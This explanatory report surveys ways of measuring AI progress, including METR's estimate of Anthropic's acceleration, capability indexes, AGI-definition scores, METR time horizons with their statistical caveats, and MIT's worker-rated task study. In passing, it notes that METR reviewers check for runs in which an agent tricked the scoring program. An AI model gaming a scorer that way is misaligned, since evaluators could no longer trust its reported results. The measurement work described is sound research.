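According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records on benchmarks, computing and staff. The earlier period falls almost entirely after the April 2024 acceleration, so this would be a second one.

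That confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it is based on only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

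A steeper line and a one-off jump can also look alike over a single year, which matters for forecasts because the jump won't repeat each year. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and suggested that Anthropic's large Mythos models brought a jump, followed by a more moderate acceleration. A jump plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the data points quite well. Anthropic's own figures from the spring fit this reading. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while the smaller, later Opus 4.7 scored only 1 point above it.

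The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

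Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what is holding research back. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgement.

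Many of Anthropic's tests are also now nearly saturated, so one or two extra correct answers can shift a model's estimated capability considerably. The tests also consist mostly of well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but says it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. The index alone can't support that forecast. METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

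### Forecasting other tests from a pooled score

If a pooled score captures something general, it should help predict results on benchmarks it doesn't include. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Its pooled score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark results that captures the most variation between models. The score excluded whichever benchmark was being predicted.

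The researchers divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted their formulas to the earlier groups and used them to predict the later models' results. When they predicted a new model's result on the missing benchmark from its pooled score, the typical error was 6.8 percentage points. The error was 8.0 points with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, 10.2 points with training compute and 14.6 with the release date.

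A real forecast is harder because nobody knows a future model's pooled score. The researchers therefore also tested complete forecasts that started from a date or an amount of compute. Some predicted the benchmark result directly, while others first predicted a pooled score or an Elo rating. The table gives typical errors for the best models of each period.

| Forecast passes through | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
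|---|---|---|
| Nothing (straight to the benchmark) | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Elo rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Pooled score | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

The pooled score lowered the error in both columns. One reason may be that it rises in a nearly straight line over time, which is easy to extrapolate, whereas a single benchmark's curve flattens near its floor and ceiling. But these errors are based on only a few leading models, so small differences between methods mean little.

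None of the six benchmarks tests agents. When Pimpale and colleagues forecast agent benchmarks, they used Elo ratings, because those were available for almost every leading model. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence that pooled scores can forecast agent performance. In early 2025 they predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and agents with simple software 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, fairly close to the higher forecast. The gap between the two forecasts was much larger than the typical error of either good method, because scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already solved 33% of the tasks with their simple software and 62% with the best public setup. Even a forecaster who knows a future model's general ability exactly may still be wrong about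 its score if someone builds better tools for it.

Epoch AI's comparison with time horizons provides more direct evidence on agents. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measures, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. The two measures therefore agree for existing models, but forecasting new ones is a harder test.

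In late 2025, Epoch AI also made a forecast by extending its average trend of 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to a score of about 161 in June 2026 on the published scale. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. The faster trend since April 2024 would have given 163 or 164, so one result isn't enough to determine which trend predicts better.

Converting index points into hours of work is riskier. The same forecast implied a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of under 3 weeks to 30 weeks. Because the time horizon doubles with about every five index points, small errors in the index become large errors in hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from the index with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated values were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times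 as long as Google's. The index may therefore be a poor guide to how long models can work unaided, even if it ranks them correctly.

### Scores that start from a definition of AGI

Epoch AI's index reflects only the abilities that people have tested. If no benchmark tests whether a model remembers what it learned a week earlier, that ability doesn't affect the score. Another way to build a composite is to start with a definition of AGI and then look for ways to test each part of it.

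An influential early version, *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared AI systems with skilled adults. An "emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled person, a "competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches the top 10%, a "virtuoso" one matches the top 1% and a "superhuman" one beats everyone. The scheme rates narrow and general systems separately. *Levels of AGI* classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

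The levels gave people a common vocabulary, but they track progress poorly. They only rank systems, a system can improve greatly without changing level, and the proposal didn't include a set of tests for assigning the general levels.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, scores AI systems out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasize breadth and did not derive them from data about which abilities matter most for work.

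The fixed definition keeps weaknesses visible. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, an ability that an index of popular benchmarks could easily have left out. The definition also sets a maximum score for each ability. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so this part of the score can't rise to reflect the groundbreaking mathematics that later models have produced. Epoch AI's index, by contrast, can keep rising as long as someone writes harder tests.

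Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 also lists ten abilities, but its list is somewhat different and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Burnell and Kelly propose testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults on the same tasks, then locating each system within the human range for each ability. The result is a profile, so there are no weights to choose. It also makes the comparison with people more concrete, since "better than 80% of adults at this" is clearer than "8 points out of 10". But a profile can't be plotted as a single line, and the position within the human range is not very informative once a system is better than everyone tested.

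### What an AGI percentage means

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the definition's 100 points. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of jobs, or that developers had put in 57% of the time or effort needed to reach AGI.

The score can be very different from the share of jobs an AI system could do. The table shows that share for two systems, assuming that every job needs a certain number of the ten abilities, chosen at random, and that a system either has an ability completely or lacks it.

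| Abilities needed for each job | System scoring 90% (lacks one ability) | System scoring 70% (lacks three abilities) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% of jobs | 70% of jobs |
| 3 | 70% | 29% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 8 | 20% | none |

The score equals the share of jobs only if each job needs a single ability. Real jobs are less strict, because people can work around a weakness. An assistant that can't form new memories can keep written notes, and a colleague can take over the parts it does badly. But someone who had to reread their notes on every client each morning would still struggle in many jobs, however good they were at mathematics.

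Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be severely impaired by something like amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. The coherence-based score, which penalises uneven abilities, gives a better warning that something is missing, but it doesn't show what is missing or which jobs need it.

Weak abilities also make the percentage hard to extrapolate. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100% around the start of 2029. Models would have to learn to store long-term memories to reach 100%, but both models scored zero on this ability, so there is no trend to extend. If long-term memory were the last ability solved, the total would go from 90% to 100%. In the table's example of jobs that need five abilities, the share of jobs the system could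 do would double from 50% to 100%.

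## Measuring AI by how long tasks take people

A time horizon expresses AI capability in hours of skilled work, a unit managers already use to plan projects, unlike capability points or percentages of AGI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure for METR, which has since revised its tasks twice to keep up with better models.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

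The 2025 version used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come mostly from a collection called HCAST and take one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench. A program scores every attempt automatically.

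| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data between formats, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster, aiming for 30 times | 8 hours |

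To time the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR staff did the one-step tasks. Altogether, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

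A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted AI performance better. For the RE-Bench problems, however, the length is always eight hours, because that is how long everyone was given. An AI agent succeeds at one of these problems if it matches the average score of people who used about that much time.

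Next, the agent attempts each task about eight times, or six in METR's current procedure. Reviewers check for runs in which it tricked the scoring program. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, even if the program gives partial credit. METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so nine variants of one task count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

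chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The values of *h* and β are those that best fit the agent's results. The formula resembles the one behind Epoch AI's index, except that a task's difficulty comes from human times instead of AI scores. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change earlier models' results.

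Suppose an agent has a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, with task length on a base-2 logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts as one step.

| Task length | β(log *h* − log *t*) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

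The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. The logistic function reaches 0.8 at 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 is 2.3 doublings. The agent's 80% time horizon is therefore 2.3 doublings below an hour, or about 12 minutes. This fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical of the models in the 2025 paper. Because β differs between models, the two horizons can grow at different rates, as they did between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

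### What an hour on the scale means

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent may need much less time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repetition doesn't make a task longer. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

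The 50% figure is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. METR originally measured GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An AI system with an eight-hour time horizon may still be unable to do an employee's daily work. The people METR timed were new to each problem, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, while most jobs include dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

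It is also hard to compare an AI system's time horizon with a person's. Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to the people they hired, who could spend up to eight hours on a task, and got a human time horizon of only about an hour and a half. They consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or abandon a hard task and start another.

### The doubling time since 2019

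In the 2025 paper, the 50% time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. It doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Later estimates of the doubling time for recent models are all shorter.

| Task set | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Original | from 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
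| Original | from 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Revised, January 2026 | from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Revised, January 2026 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Extended, November 2026 | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The January revision shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, GPT-4's fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, which made the growth between them look faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the estimates for the earliest models still came from the old tasks.

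In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. It also warns that results depend more on modelling assumptions as AI models come close to completing the whole task set.

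In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To locate the 50% point, an evaluator needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If few tasks are hard enough, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumption that success keeps falling along the same S-shaped curve as tasks get longer.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

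Forecasts based on the long-run trend would have been too slow. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a central estimate of mid-2029, while extending only the trend since 2024 pointed to 2027. They had little confidence in the faster forecast, which was based on only seven models. A working month is about two doublings beyond a working week, so at the November rate models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027.

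Long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the exact time horizon of any model. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month. If its true horizon was half that, a forecast starting from o1 would need one extra doubling, or about seven months at the long-run rate. If the doubling time was twice as long, the eight doublings would take almost five more years.

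### Tasks that need judgement

Even the longest tasks on METR's older list had answers that a program could check. The November update also included work that needs judgement, chosen because it matters for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

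Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to this kind of work because success, in choosing a research direction for example, may take months to become clear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models did poorly on them, but said much more work is needed. One round of results can't show how quickly models are improving at judgement, and two kinds of task are a small sample of the work that requires it.

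Kinniment and colleagues warn that measurement is becoming more difficult, and one reason is cost. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost $100,000. Timing people on week-long tasks would cost far more. At $144 an hour, the rate Kwa and colleagues used for an experienced engineer, three 40-hour attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost about $860,000. If half of all attempts failed, as often happens on METR's longer tasks, getting three successful times for each task would cost about twice as much.

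Scoring also gets harder, because a program can't easily score an open-ended project and even experts may disagree about one. In a side experiment, Kwa and colleagues had people grade proposed changes to METR's own software. The correlation between graders' scores was only 50% to 60% for outside contractors, compared with 88% to 91% for people who maintained the software. A reliable test of judgement may therefore need insiders to grade it, and they are hard to hire in large numbers.

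### Why the line looks straight

METR's original tasks take people between one second and 30 hours, a range of almost 17 doublings. This range of difficulty is much wider than ARC-AGI-3's, so results rise gradually instead of jumping. METR's chart also has a logarithmic axis, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line.

METR's first measurements used only the longer tasks, on which GPT-3 scored zero, so they could cover only models from 2023 onwards. METR then added one-step tasks to include GPT-2 and GPT-3. The doubling time since 2023 on the longer tasks was 172 days, compared with 207 days for all models, and the difference could be due to chance.

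The range of task lengths still has gaps. GPT-3.5 completed 95% of the one-step tasks but only 1% of the HCAST tasks, so its time horizon falls between the two groups. METR has very few tasks there, so GPT-3.5's position on the chart depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

Steady doubling could also reflect a real regularity, because halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a system can complete. METR's records suggest that models improved partly by leaving fewer errors uncorrected. In 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 attempts that researchers examined, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

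But equal distances on the chart don't represent equal advances. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be that a ten-minute task just has longer instructions than a five-minute one. METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

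Leading models crossed this easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and late 2024, when an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in that period may therefore be an artefact of the scale, as Lewis also suspects for other reasons. But if ability had been rising at a constant pace, growth in the time horizon should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes. It stayed fast until the time horizon reached a working week, so the easy stretch can't explain the whole speedup.

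### Cleaner than real work

Real projects often have unclear goals, changing circumstances and irreversible mistakes. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such features of "messiness". The average task had 3.2 and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted.

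In METR's defence, models were improving just as quickly on the messier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. If messiness shortens the time horizon by a constant factor, it delays each milestone without changing the trend. A factor of 33, for example, would mean a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the November rate.

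This defence covers only the moderately messy tasks that METR had. Naam objects that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut problems, and uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark and workplace horizons is growing. METR's later work gives the objection some support, since agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran automatic checks. The evidence therefore supports the time horizon well as a measure of self-contained programming work, but much less well as a measure of what a company can hand over to an agent.

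### A few long tasks and the people who did them

The newest models' results depend on the longest tasks, and METR has few of those. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing conclusions about AGI, or about competition between the US and China, from just 14 tasks. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range. With so few tasks, a developer could also raise a model's score considerably by training it on similar ones.

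METR's published intervals reflect this shortage. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes on the original tasks, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. On the revised set, the estimate was 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729, but its upper end is still more than four times its lower end. These intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

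The errors for different models are correlated, though. If the long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every strong model will look better than it should. This makes comparisons between models, and the slope of the trend, more reliable than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the slope by allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

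The slope could still be biased if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they would for an average professional. Recent models would then have longer time horizons than METR reports, and growth would have been faster. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

Knowing a project affects how long a task takes even more than skill does. In the experiment with METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. An hour on METR's scale is therefore an hour for a capable newcomer, and an employer can expect an agent to replace much less than an hour of an experienced employee's time.

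### Difficult for people, difficult for AI

How long a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI on average. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of that time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates. Much of that probably comes from the contrast between tasks that take seconds and tasks that take hours, because Fithian found almost no relationship among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes.

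Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI models. The simplest of METR's software jobs was to write comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. AI models never completed it in about 30 attempts, but they consistently completed another five-minute job, adding a step that created a missing folder. The human contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the project.

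Capability indexes instead estimate difficulty from AI results. That approach would fit the models' scores better but would no longer measure difficulty in human time. As a compromise, Fithian fits a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve predicted results better on data left out of the fit. Fithian recommends publishing such curves with every time horizon, which would let readers see where a tenfold increase is a large advance and where it is a small one.

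### Is half the time good enough?

A 50% success rate can be useful if attempts are quick to check. METR's maintainers needed about three and a half minutes to review an agent's attempt. If an agent succeeds half the time on a 20-minute repair, a maintainer will review two attempts on average, which takes seven minutes instead of 20. This assumes that a retry can succeed after a failure. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and a maintainer would have had to do those tasks anyway.

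A 50% success rate is statistically the easiest to measure because results near it include plenty of both successes and failures. METR also publishes the 80% time horizon. In the 2025 paper, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend.

That expectation is hard to check. The imaginary agent with a one-hour time horizon would have a 99% time horizon of about 18 seconds, if the curve still holds at that success rate. Confirming this would take a large number of very short tasks with practically no errors, since one broken task in a hundred could make a perfect agent score only 99%. METR's chart is therefore of little help in judging when an agent can run a payroll system unsupervised.

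### Other kinds of work and the limit of the scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls the original focus on software and research tasks an important limitation. METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, but the time horizons differed. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a time horizon of a week in programming might have one of minutes in another occupation.

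Even within programming, the result depends on the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of less than a minute on that benchmark, compared with more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had 51 minutes, compared with 39. The doubling time was around 70 days, half of what METR's tasks gave for models from the same year. The human times probably caused much of the difference. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the software, and METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four fixes that the annotators had put at under 15. If the estimates are too low for easy tasks, weak models get time horizons that are too short, and progress looks faster than it is.

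The milestone of one working month comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that a system able to outperform most experts who have a month to do a task would have to be good at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Ngo meant tasks of every kind, so a one-month time horizon in software alone would not meet his standard.

AGI has no finite value on METR's scale, because a system that could complete at least half of everything experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. A time horizon that keeps doubling at a fixed rate never becomes infinite, so either the growth must eventually become faster than exponential or the forecaster must choose a finite time horizon that is close enough. Choosing ten years instead of one month adds almost seven doublings, which would take about two years at the November rate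 and almost four at the rate in the 2025 paper.

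## Evidence from practical work

METR's automatic scoring doesn't cover most of the work people do, because no program can mark a lesson plan or a sales proposal. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked people who do each job to judge AI's attempts at it. The title contrasts two ways AI might take over tasks. In a crashing wave, models go within a few years from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, then do the same with longer tasks. In a rising tide, success rates climb slowly on short and long tasks alike.

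### How workers judged the models

The MIT researchers published their first results in April 2026 and updated them in July. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened its 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 for which a language model seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%, which ruled out purely physical work. GPT-5 then turned each task into realistic examples of about 150 words that contained all the information needed. 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered the examples in up to 700 words.

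The raters were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker first confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then rated answers from five models and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers didn't tell the workers that AI had written the answers. They replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because it failed quality checks, for reasons such as implausible time estimates. The final sample has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Half of the examples would take a person more than 2.75 hours.

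The ratings run from 1 to 9 and reflect how a manager would view the answer. The models' success rate depends heavily on the minimum rating that counts as success.

| Standard | Lowest rating that counts | Share of answers that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, at least after editing | 4 | about 90% or more |
| Usable without edits | 7 | 60% |
| As good as an average worker's | 8 | 50% |
| Better than an average worker's | 9 | 27% |

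Mertens and colleagues mostly count a rating of 7 or more as success. By that standard, success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the sample covers only tasks with a written part.

Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and length had no measurable effect in about half of the job families. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which fits a "rising tide" pattern of broad improvement.

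### A ten-point gain and a 43-fold gain

On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025, or eight percentage points a year. Over the same period, the length of task they could complete at any fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. The same ratings can therefore look like steady improvement or explosive growth, depending on the measure.

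The explanation lies in the fitted curve:

chance of success = σ(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *T*)

Here *T* is the task's length, σ is the logistic function, and *b* is −0.27. The logistic function converts 0.41 into a success rate of 60% and 0.85 into 70%, so the models' improvement from 60% to 70% raised its input by 0.44. Making a task ten times as long lowers the input by only 0.27. The better models could therefore take on tasks 10^(0.44/0.27), or about 43, times as long before their success rate fell back to 60%. That is 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months, close to the published figure.

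When Mertens and colleagues applied their formula to METR's data, *b* was −1.08. With this steeper slope, the same ten-point gain would multiply task length by only 2.6, and the doubling time would be 11 months. The table compares the two slopes, starting from 60% on 90-minute tasks in both cases.

| Task length | Flat slope, before | Flat slope, after | Steep slope, before | Steep slope, after |
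|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 66% | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 15 hours | 53% | 64% | 34% | 44% |
| 150 hours | 47% | 58% | 15% | 21% |
| Length at which success is 60% | 1.5 hours | 65 hours | 1.5 hours | 3.8 hours |

A flat slope also makes the time horizon very sensitive to the chosen success rate. At 60% success the calculation gives a horizon of 65 hours, but at 80% the models' horizon never exceeded about five minutes. Only a tenth of the examples would take a person more than 25 hours, so the 65-hour figure also depends on sparse data.

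Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They point out that if the curve of success rate against task length is almost flat, a very slight rise gives an extremely short doubling time even though models can do hardly any more work. Their results for the highest quality standard, work better than an average worker's, come close to this. The length of task models could do at that standard doubled every 1.6 months, yet the failure rate was falling so slowly that it would take 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. For work that only had to be usable, the doubling time was longer (2.7 months), but the failure rate was halving faster, every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Length was not a main reason for failure on these tasks, as it needs to be for a time horizon to be informative.

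If the trend continues, models will produce usable answers to between 88% and 97% of such tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest models in their study date from August 2025, so the forecast does not reflect anything that changed in 2026.

### Why length mattered so little

Several features of the study could have flattened the curve. METR's tasks include some that take seconds, which models almost always complete, and O\*NET has no tasks that simple. But when Mertens and colleagues removed METR's shortest tasks, the slope hardly changed (−0.99). Workers may also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would make length appear to matter less than it does. The researchers calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, which they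 consider implausible.

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks are mostly software problems with one correct result. Yet in their own data, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together. The survey's format is a more likely cause. A market analysis may take someone 25 hours because the figures are scattered across ten systems and two colleagues are slow to reply. A 150-word example that supplies the figures and asks for at most 700 words removes most of what made the task long. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their examples exclude work with files and software, as well as repeated interaction with other people.

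The study also can't show how suddenly AI goes from failing at a single task to succeeding, because workers rated only one or two examples of each task. Suppose AI learns to do each of 1,000 tasks overnight, on dates spread evenly over ten years. The average success rate would rise smoothly by ten points a year, but every worker who specialised in one task would see a sudden change. The ratings are good evidence against a wave that moves from short tasks to long ones. They also count against waves that move through one occupation at a time, since newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, but they don't rule out sudden jumps on individual tasks.

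### Finished products and whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 US occupations, compares AI outputs with work that people produced for the same assignments. This avoids the need to define "usable", but it measures how good a model's work is relative to theirs, not whether the work is acceptable. A model that wins half of its comparisons matches those people, though a manager might still reject both versions. A model could also lose every comparison to a slightly better expert even if its work is always acceptable.

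A comparison score can also jump. If all experts produced work of the same quality and all graders agreed, a model that improved from slightly worse than the experts to slightly better would go from winning no comparisons to winning all of them. In practice, the score changes gradually partly because experts' work varies in quality and graders disagree.

The Remote Labor Index is a much harder test because agents must complete whole freelance projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which introduced the worker-rated study in April, reported that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. More capable agents have come out since, so the failure rate has probably fallen.

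An agent that fails 95% of projects may still succeed at 70% of the single tasks within them. Suppose a client orders a nine-page website and accepts it only if every page is right. An agent that gets each page right 70% of the time, independently of the others, scores 70% when graded by page but only 4% when graded by project.

| Pages that are right | Nine-page projects that are right |
|---|---|
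| 60% | 1% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 63% |

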